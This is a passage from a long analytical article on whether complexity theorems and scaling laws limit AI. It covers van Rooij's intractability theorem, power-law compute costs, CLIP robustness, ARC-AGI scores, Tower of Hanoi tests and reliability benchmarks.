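One of their main targets was the claim that current methods are bound to produce human-level AI. They argue that anyone who claims this must have a feasible procedure that is guaranteed to find such an AI. Developers have no such guarantee. But that doesn't prove the search will fail, and engineers often build things without a guarantee of success.

A report on the Dutch studies site Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more cautious version of the theorem, taken from a talk by van Rooij. It describes learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which leaves room for inductive bias.

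Van Rooij and colleagues, who support the theorem, hold that impressive AI systems look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They expect this to continue, because a feasible learning procedure must leave large errors. They also argue that engineers could not build separate models of language, perception and reasoning and then combine them. If both steps were feasible, together they would be a feasible way to model all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. These conclusions follow if the theorem applies to human behaviour, but they give no independent reason to think that it does.

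Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems miss even the theorem's low standard is hard to believe. There are about 10^143 possible replies of 100 characters, if each character is a letter or a space. Even if 10^50 of them were natural replies to a given question, random guessing would produce one with a probability of only 10^−93. A chatbot that replied naturally once in a hundred attempts would beat chance by a factor of 10^91, and current chatbots do far better than that. They could answer that performance must fall towards chance as situations become more complex, but the theorem sets no threshold for that complexity, so the prediction is difficult to test. They also suggest that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which would let them dismiss any good result.

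Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original theorem. The same year, van Rooij and Guest restated their result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article that warns psychologists against using AI systems as theories of the mind or as substitutes for human participants. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. The main text cites the 2024 theorem as established and doesn't address the objection about D. Much of the article's advice doesn't need the theorem, because a model could predict human behaviour perfectly and still not explain it. According to Radboud University, where van Rooij works, the article compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

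### Unfamiliar inputs and digital hardware

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would concern failure on familiar kinds of input rather than brittleness, because Ingenia's program faces situations from the same distribution as its training examples. A system could handle familiar inputs and still break down when the distribution changed. If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would imply something worse than brittleness, because no feasible training would give useful results even in ordinary situations once they were complex enough.

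The theorem isn't specific to digital machines either. The strings of 0s and 1s only represent situations and behaviours, and Ingenia may use any means to produce the program. Van Rooij and Guest apply the same limits to human scientists, arguing that no efficient and reliable procedure can generate theories of cognition. The theorem also assumes that a program with sufficiently human-like behaviour exists, and allows it to run in polynomial time. An ordinary digital computer could run that program if somebody found it.

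## How much does each gain from scale cost?

Worst-case theorems don't determine how fast real models improve. Developers measure this by training models of many sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, that relates a model's error to its size, training data or computation. Critics cite scaling laws to argue that further progress will cost too much, while supporters of large models cite the same laws to argue that progress is dependable.

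### The arithmetic of a power law

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half. Developers average the loss over text that they kept out of training. The average roughly follows the formula

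L = L₀ + kC^(−a),

where C is the computation used in training. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because nobody can predict every word of a text. The rest is the reducible loss. The exponent a determines how fast it falls, and the coefficient k sets its overall size.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much computation. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The table shows what different exponents would mean at that rate.

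| Exponent (a) | Computation to halve the reducible loss | Computation to cut it to a tenth | Time to halve it at current growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times | 10 months |
| 1/6 | 64 times | 1 million times | 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 4.3 years |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10^20 times | 8.6 years |

At any of these exponents, the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of times the reducible loss is halved, but polynomially with one over that loss. A critic who counts each halving as one unit of progress therefore sees exponential growth, while a supporter who plots the same data on log-log axes sees a straight line that shows no sign of levelling off.

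Neither description makes the curve an example of exponential search, because the scaling formula does not include the number of parts. Polynomial growth can still require more resources than is practical.

### Where the exponent comes from

One theory connects the exponent to the curse of dimensionality. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) assume that a network divides the surface on which its data lie into small cells and fits a simple linear rule inside each. If the surface has d dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). For a smooth function, the error of a linear rule shrinks with the square of the cell's width, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

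Sharma and Kaplan tested this on networks that learned to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents came out close to 4/d. Language models fit the formula less well. Their loss fell with an exponent of about 0.076, which corresponds to 53 dimensions and means that halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. But when Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension from the activity inside such models, they got at least 90, so the models were improving faster than the formula predicts. They had expected such exceptions, because a network can exploit simple structure in a task. If the task splits into independent parts, for example, only the part with the most dimensions determines the exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) and *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024)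 also trace the exponents to the dimension of the data.

On this theory, the resources needed for each gain do grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the data and the task determine that number, and it stays the same as the model grows. To use the theory as an argument against general AI, a critic would have to show that coping with unfamiliar situations involves many more dimensions than predicting text does.

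A theory specific to language is more encouraging. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) argues that more text helps mainly by letting a model use words from further back. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). Any sample of P tokens also contains chance correlations, which shrink as P^(−1/2), and a model can use a real correlation only once it is larger than these. The usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Uncertainty about the next token, given n tokens of context, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ), so the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

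They measured β and γ in two collections of text and predicted an exponent of 0.185 for short machine-written stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Small models they trained from scratch improved at about these rates, although they had not fitted the theory to those results.

This bears on the claim that a learner must see every combination. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^40 possible contexts of ten tokens and 10^400 of 100 tokens. Yet with the value of β for the stories, using ten times as much context takes only about 58 times as much text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the curse of dimensionality to affect shallow networks and methods based on counting phrases, but not the deep networks they tested. Their experiments covered a useful context of only a few tens of tokens, so they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

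Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, instead attribute the exponents to the models' design. Current models turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. It slows learning as the predictions become sharper, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for both training time and data. Errors due to limited width and depth produce the same exponent for the number of parameters. A developer uses computation best by increasing data and parameters each in proportion to the square root of computation, so the exponent for computation is half of 1/3, or 1/6. In Liu and Gore's view, the details of the data affect the coefficients but not the exponents.

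Liu and Gore's formula fits several published families of models, but they call it a hypothesis that needs more testing. The formula also conflicts with the lower data exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues found. If Liu and Gore are right, each gain takes a large increase in scale because of the kind of network used, and a different design might need a smaller increase.

### Coveney and Succi's wall

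*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) gives the most pessimistic reading of the exponents. Coveney and Succi work on computer simulation, where scientists routinely ask how much computation an extra digit of accuracy requires. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, the exponent is 1/2, so a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times the computation. For language models, they took their figures from a 2020 study by OpenAI. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, a tenfold cut takes ten billion times the computation. With the study's exponent of 0.05 for computation, it takes 10^20 times as much. They conclude that making these models reliable enough for science is intractable by any reasonable measure.

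Their formula, however, treats all of the loss as reducible error. Suppose that only 30% of a model's loss is reducible and that this part falls with an exponent of 1/6. The total loss will then fall, at first, with an exponent of 0.05, because 30% of 1/6 is 0.05. The same curve could therefore yield both Coveney and Succi's figure and Liu and Gore's. In this example, no amount of computation would cut the total loss to a tenth, because 70% of it comes from the unpredictability of the text and not from the model's mistakes.

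Coveney and Succi themselves warn that the loss is a poor measure of quality. Mispredicting a word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. They also point out that a typical grid-based simulation method would have an exponent below 0.1 in more than 20 dimensions. Language models handle far more dimensions, so they do well by this comparison.

Coveney and Succi suggest that the exponents are low because networks learn by producing distributions with many extreme values, which take far more data to estimate accurately than a bell curve. They present this as a likely mechanism but don't show that it produces the measured exponents. They add that the number of coincidental correlations grows as datasets get larger. They don't attribute the low exponents to exponential search either.

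Their calculation covers plain language models but not models that reason at length before answering. They suggest a more productive arrangement, in which a language model proposes ideas and other parts of the system evaluate them. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 used this arrangement.

### Ord on the price of reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They can also increase inference, the computation a model does each time it answers, by letting it write out longer reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two using graphs OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much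 reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord then estimated what it would take to match one of the jumps between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Each jump took about 100 times as much pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. According to earlier research, about 1,000 times as much inference has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would have to grow about a millionfold.

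Developers had already managed increases of this size by late 2025, but only because they started from a tiny share of the training budget. xAI reported that reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 used about as much computation as pre-training. Ord estimates that another millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production. Longer reasoning would then be the main way left to turn computation into better results, and users pay for it with every answer. If a model writes 30 times as many tokens, each answer costs about 30 times as much.

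Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the evidence thin. Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs whose horizontal axes mostly lacked numbers. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in computation as an older one. If that held for the largest models, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall below 100.

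### The falling price of a fixed result

Epoch AI also replies that the costs Ord describes fall over time. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed only 5 million tokens to reach that score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

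Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reached similar figures in *The Price of Progress* by combining benchmark scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. To separate technical progress from competition and cheaper chips, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, and subtracted the fall in hardware prices. Better algorithms cut the cost of a given result about threefold each year. But the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers made models larger and let them reason for longer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, performance at a fixed price improved about half as fast as performance overall.

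So last year's ability now costs users much less, while the best available costs more. Epoch AI cautions that some of the savings come from distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. Heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may partly reflect abilities that don't carry over to other work.

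Headline figures may also overstate how much better algorithms help at a fixed scale. Earlier research estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by removing improvements from small models one at a time. At that scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. In their analysis, the transformer improved the exponent, so its advantage grew with computation, whereas most later refinements improved only the coefficient. The researchers extrapolated from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the exact shares are uncertain.

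Choosing training data more carefully could also bring savings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated that better data selection contributed a factor of three or less up to 2023, and considered even that very uncertain. Its potential may be greater. Cagnetta and colleagues cite 2022 research by Sorscher and others in which carefully selecting examples made the error fall faster than a power law.

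### What a lower loss buys

A small drop in the loss can bring a large gain in ability. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a particular skill, such as multiplying two numbers. If the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from one half to one, its average loss falls by only 0.0007. The total loss is around 2, so the drop would be too small to see on a graph.

Errors also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that fails at 1% of steps will complete the task 37% of the time. Halving the failure rate raises this to 61%. It also doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, from about 69 steps to 138.

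METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or increased nearly sevenfold each year. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has instead risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Progress in leading models over much the same period therefore looks exponential on one scale and linear on the other. A critic who says that exponential spending buys only linear progress has to explain why the linear scale is the right one.

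Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of successful work by AI with the cost of human work on the same tasks. For tasks at the limit of each model's time horizon, the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise from one leading model to the next. Capping the spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of the time horizon.

### A high price and a limit

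Spending cannot keep growing as it has. According to Epoch AI's figures, training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a training run costs $1 billion now, its successor in five years would cost about $525 billion. Money or electricity could run out long before the formula stops working.

But progress could continue even if budgets stopped growing. One of the estimates that Tadepalli collects implies that better algorithms cut the pre-training needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these gains mean that a fixed budget buys about four times as much effective compute each year. With an exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much effective compute, which would take three years at that rate (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). It would take five years with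 an exponent of 0.1 and ten with an exponent of 0.05.

The lowest estimate in Tadepalli's collection is a gain of about 9% a year. It includes only the algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, which may be closer to what a developer with a fixed budget can expect. At that rate, the three times become about 8.5, 14 and 28 years. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is a factor of 2.5 a year, but he stresses that the estimates differ widely.

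These forecasts estimate what each gain will cost, and that cost may become too high for a particular use at a particular time. This is a serious objection to confident predictions that scale alone will soon produce general AI. But none of the forecasts includes a level of ability that digital machines cannot pass, so they do not support the claim that general AI is impossible.

### Average loss and unfamiliar inputs

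Scaling curves are also a very poor measure of brittleness. Developers usually measure the loss on text from the same sources as the training data, and as Coveney and Succi point out, accuracy can fall sharply on data from elsewhere. The loss is also an average, so if one input in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar kind, a model can fail on every such input and the loss will barely change.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 image models. Each tenfold increase in a concept's examples raised performance on it by roughly the same amount, so steady gains required exponentially more examples. If each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, going from 40% to 80% takes 10,000 times as many examples. The models also did poorly on a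 new set of test images showing rare concepts.

This is good evidence that the models of the time were weak on things they had seldom seen. It doesn't show that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of parts in a scene, which is what Yuille and Liu feared. The amount of data needed also depends on how developers collect it. If a concept appears in one image out of a million, a random collection needs ten billion images to include 10,000 examples of it. Developers who know the concept is missing can look for those 10,000 directly, but they can't do this for a situation nobody has thought of.

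## Do larger models cope better with unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers test whether larger models are less brittle by changing the inputs and measuring how far performance falls. They have done this longest with image classifiers.

### Image classifiers outside their training data

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. But most classifiers trained on ImageNet are about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

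Better classifiers also did better on the new photographs, but only by about as much as their accuracy on the old ones predicted. Researchers therefore look at effective robustness, a model's accuracy on changed images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Suppose classifiers that score 76% on the original images usually score 64% on the new ones. A model that scores 76% on the original images and 70% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of six percentage points.

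CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Earlier classifiers had learned from about a million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Training adjusted two networks, one for images and one for text, until each image matched its own caption better than other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the best match. OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

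| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The gap in the last row is partly an artefact. That test consists of images the earlier classifier got wrong, and ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on them because it is similar to that classifier. The other gaps are also large. On sketches, for instance, CLIP lost 16 points and ResNet-101 lost 51. But as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so outsiders had to trust OpenAI's own analysis of how much the data overlapped with the tests.

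### Better generalisation or broader training data?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* rules out the number of training images as the cause. Enlarging a training set without changing its mix of images raises accuracy on both the original and the changed tests, but effective robustness stays the same. Captions do not seem to be essential either, because a model trained without language matched CLIP's effective robustness, according to the review of earlier work in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). The main remaining explanation is the variety of the training data.

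More training data can even make a model less robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared several sources of captioned images and found that none was best on every test of unfamiliar images. Combining sources tended to produce less robust models than using the best source alone.

Varied training data might help by teaching a network features that work on all kinds of images. Or it might help only because it includes images like those in the test, which are then no longer unfamiliar. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed the training images closest to the test images until CLIP's training set was no more similar to the tests than ImageNet was, then trained CLIP again on the rest. CLIP lost some accuracy but remained far more robust than an ordinary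 ImageNet classifier.

Their follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), gave a less favourable result. They sorted the training images by style, then trained some versions of CLIP on natural photographs and others on renditions such as drawings and paintings. CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and renditions depended on whether it had trained on such images, while its robustness on natural photographs hardly changed. So CLIP benefited from having seen a style before, even though it did not need a near-copy of each test image.

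Medical imaging shows a similar pattern. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) measured how closely each test scan resembled its nearest neighbour in the training set. More varied training sets contained closer neighbours, and the networks reconstructed scans better when those neighbours were closer.

These tests provide little evidence about exponential growth, because they change only one or two things at a time. A thousand categories in ten styles make 10,000 combinations, and 400 million images would include an average of 40,000 examples of each. Yuille and Liu were worried about scenes in which many more parts vary. Uselis and colleagues found that versions of CLIP were far from perfect even on new pairs of properties.

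### Puzzles and games built to be new

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that practice on one task would not reveal the answer to the next. Each task in the original version and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by removing everything except the largest shape. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. A 30 × 30 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways, so guessing won't work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

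ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to get there. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

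up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs ten times as many actions as that player therefore gets only 1%, even if it wins. This makes low scores look worse than a simple failure rate would. But the organisers also planned to stop a model at five times the human count, where a finished level would still earn 4%. A total below 1% then means that the models left most of the levels unfinished.

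Scores rose very quickly over the next eight months.

| Result reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
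| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises the older parts when they get too long. The fairness of the adapted setup was disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. The adapted scores are legitimate by his criterion, though they make it harder to compare companies.

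The difference between the columns also suggests that limited memory caused some of the failures. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points without any change to its weights because it could access its earlier reasoning. Failures that disappear with better memory are not evidence that the games require an impossible amount of search.

The best models also won without trying every possible sequence of actions. If a game offers five actions per turn and takes 50 turns, there are about 10^35 possible sequences. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In the standard setup, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The test cost about $48,000 at medium effort but only about $26,000 at maximum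 effort, because the model won in fewer moves.

### What practice does to novelty

A test meant to be unfamiliar becomes less so once developers know what it looks like. They can train a model on the published games or on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize uses unpublished games for its official scores, so a model cannot just remember the solutions, but the general format is public.

Practice on one game may be useless for another. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, researchers wrote software to help Claude Opus 4.6 with a game they knew. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Practice with a whole puzzle format transfers better. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles and altered versions of them. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in the original ARC-AGI,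 a score that had previously required much larger models. It solved only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A high score on an established test may therefore come more from practice with the format than from general ability or model size.

The earliest results are the best evidence of how models handle a format before anyone has practised it, and they support the critics. In May 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a single action did without working out how the whole game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris and Pong. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout and wasted its moves on that wrong theory. This is the kind of failure to expect when a model relies on guidance from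 training in an unfamiliar situation.

By September, however, a digital system was solving unpublished games almost perfectly. Even if its developers had trained it on many similar games, it still had to work out rules it had not seen. People also bring years of experience with games and everyday objects to the test. The results therefore show that digital AI can handle new rules within a familiar format, but not how well it will do when the format itself is new. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to require new ideas, in early 2027. Scores from the first few days will be more informative than those from a year later. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are better evidence of novelty in one respect, because no developer could have trained a model on their solutions.

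### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Another way to test for brittleness is to make the same task larger. Nouha Dziri and colleagues did this in *Faith and Fate* (2023) with multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. After they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed almost completely at larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen instead of applying a general method.

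The work in long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, not exponentially. Three-digit numbers take 9 single-digit products and four-digit numbers take 16. But the chance of getting every step right can shrink exponentially as the number of steps grows. If a model has a 59% chance of getting all 9 products right, and errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of getting all 16 right. GPT-4 scored only 4% on four-digit numbers, so random errors alone cannot explain its failure.

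Better training can remove part of the problem. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber taught a small network to multiply by showing it all the intermediate steps and then gradually taking them away. The network, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. But it had trained on numbers of that size, so the result doesn't show whether it could multiply larger ones.

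Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to reasoning models, using four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on simple versions of the puzzles, while reasoning models were ahead on moderately complex ones. Both kinds failed completely once the puzzles grew beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit.

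The Tower of Hanoi is an odd choice for testing search, because a simple method solves it without any searching. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves T(n) is therefore

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks and 1,048,575 with twenty. The number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks, so any person or machine that has to write them all out needs exponential time. At one move a second, a person who never made a mistake would need about twelve days for twenty disks.

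Alex Lawsen raised this and other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he later said had begun as a joke. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, that is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so the models were certain to fail on larger towers. Some instances of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution, yet the researchers marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, the models wrote it correctly.

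These objections don't explain all of the failures. The models began to fail at around eight to ten disks, well within the token limit, and giving them the method made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not a river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that it had seen few such river puzzles in training. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests and found that models still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they worked in smaller stages. But the models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones.

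In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then got language models to solve the twenty-disk tower without an error. Each request contained the method and the current position, and asked for just one move. Their software repeated the request until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes, k. If a model picks the right move 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong move wins the vote only about once in 99^k times. That is one error in about a million moves for k = 3, and one in about 96 million for k = 4. A lead of four takes only slightly more than four requests on average.

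So an unreliable model can still complete a long task if someone can divide it into short steps and the errors are random. Without such help, length is still a problem. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated research projects of different lengths. In one type of project, a model listed as Flash succeeded every time at the shortest level, 96% of the time at the middle level and 6% at the longest. The stages of the longest projects were no harder, but by then the older records no longer fitted into the text the model could take into account. Stronger models did better overall on the hardest set of tasks, where a model listed as Sol solved 71 of 84, Flash solved 32 and a reference solver solved 79.

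### Programs with unseen structures

Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows exactly what data they were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which inputs are unfamiliar to them. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on data they generated themselves. They listed about seven million short programs, each a formula built from an input x and up to six operations, such as addition, sine and square root. They trained each network on a million of these programs, then gave it 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from an unfamiliar program and asked it to write a program that reproduced them all.

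Voigt and colleagues measured how unusual each program was by its distance from the centre of the collection. They did this separately for behaviour (the shape of the program's graph) and structure (how its operations fit together). In each case, they trained networks only on the nearest 80% of programs, then tested them on new programs from the same region and on the outlying 20%.

| Property and number of tries | New programs from the training region | Outlying programs |
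|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, one try | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Behaviour, ten tries | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure, one try | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure, ten tries | 41.6% | 30.5% |

The networks handled unusual behaviour as well as ordinary behaviour, but did worse when the answer needed an unusual structure. With one try, they solved about 30% fewer of these programs than programs in the training region. Ten tries more than doubled their success on unusual structures, but they still solved about 27% fewer than in the training region with the same number of tries.

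Extra tries also helped less than they would if failures were random. If every program had a 13% chance of being solved on each try, ten tries would solve 75% of them. They actually solved 30.5%, which suggests that the networks had almost no chance of solving many of the programs. Repeated guessing is an inefficient way to search when the guesses keep falling in the wrong part of the search space.

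Larger networks did better, but each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the computation needed by a constant factor, and the gap for unusual structures widened. This is good evidence for the version of the critics' argument in which exponential growth forces a system to rely on guidance that works badly on unfamiliar problems. Varied training data made the guidance more robust. A network trained on a mixture of behaviours and structures solved about 19% of the programs in each of three differently chosen test sets, while one trained mainly for variety of behaviour solved 30.5% of programs from its own distribution and only about 10% from the other two.

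It is unclear how far these results apply to leading models. The networks had at most eight layers and wrote each answer directly, without reasoning step by step or revising a program after seeing it fail. The outlying programs may also be harder for any learner. Voigt and colleagues recommend combining such networks with a search that deliberately tries new structures and tests the results, which ordinary digital computers can run.

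### Reliability on easy and everyday tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependable models are on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model has to answer consistently across the variants and across repeated attempts.

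The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. Much of that drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Among twelve representative models, consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so the best models were much more consistent than the weakest, as well as more accurate on average.

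Models fail less often on easy tasks in general than on these questions, because the researchers started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. Counting the mugs in a picture doesn't involve an enormous search, and if a model miscounts them because it has misread the picture, reasoning for longer will not help much.

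Repeated tests can separate occasional slips from consistent failures. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images and land records to each model three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193, right once or twice on 13 and always wrong on 20. Voting across attempts might fix some of the 13 but not the 20. A weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, was right on only some attempts for 100 questions. The six leading models were less consistent on questions that involved mapping than on those they could compute from the records, which again suggests that vision is a weak point.

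Most real jobs are harder to score than these tests, so Epoch AI graded models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

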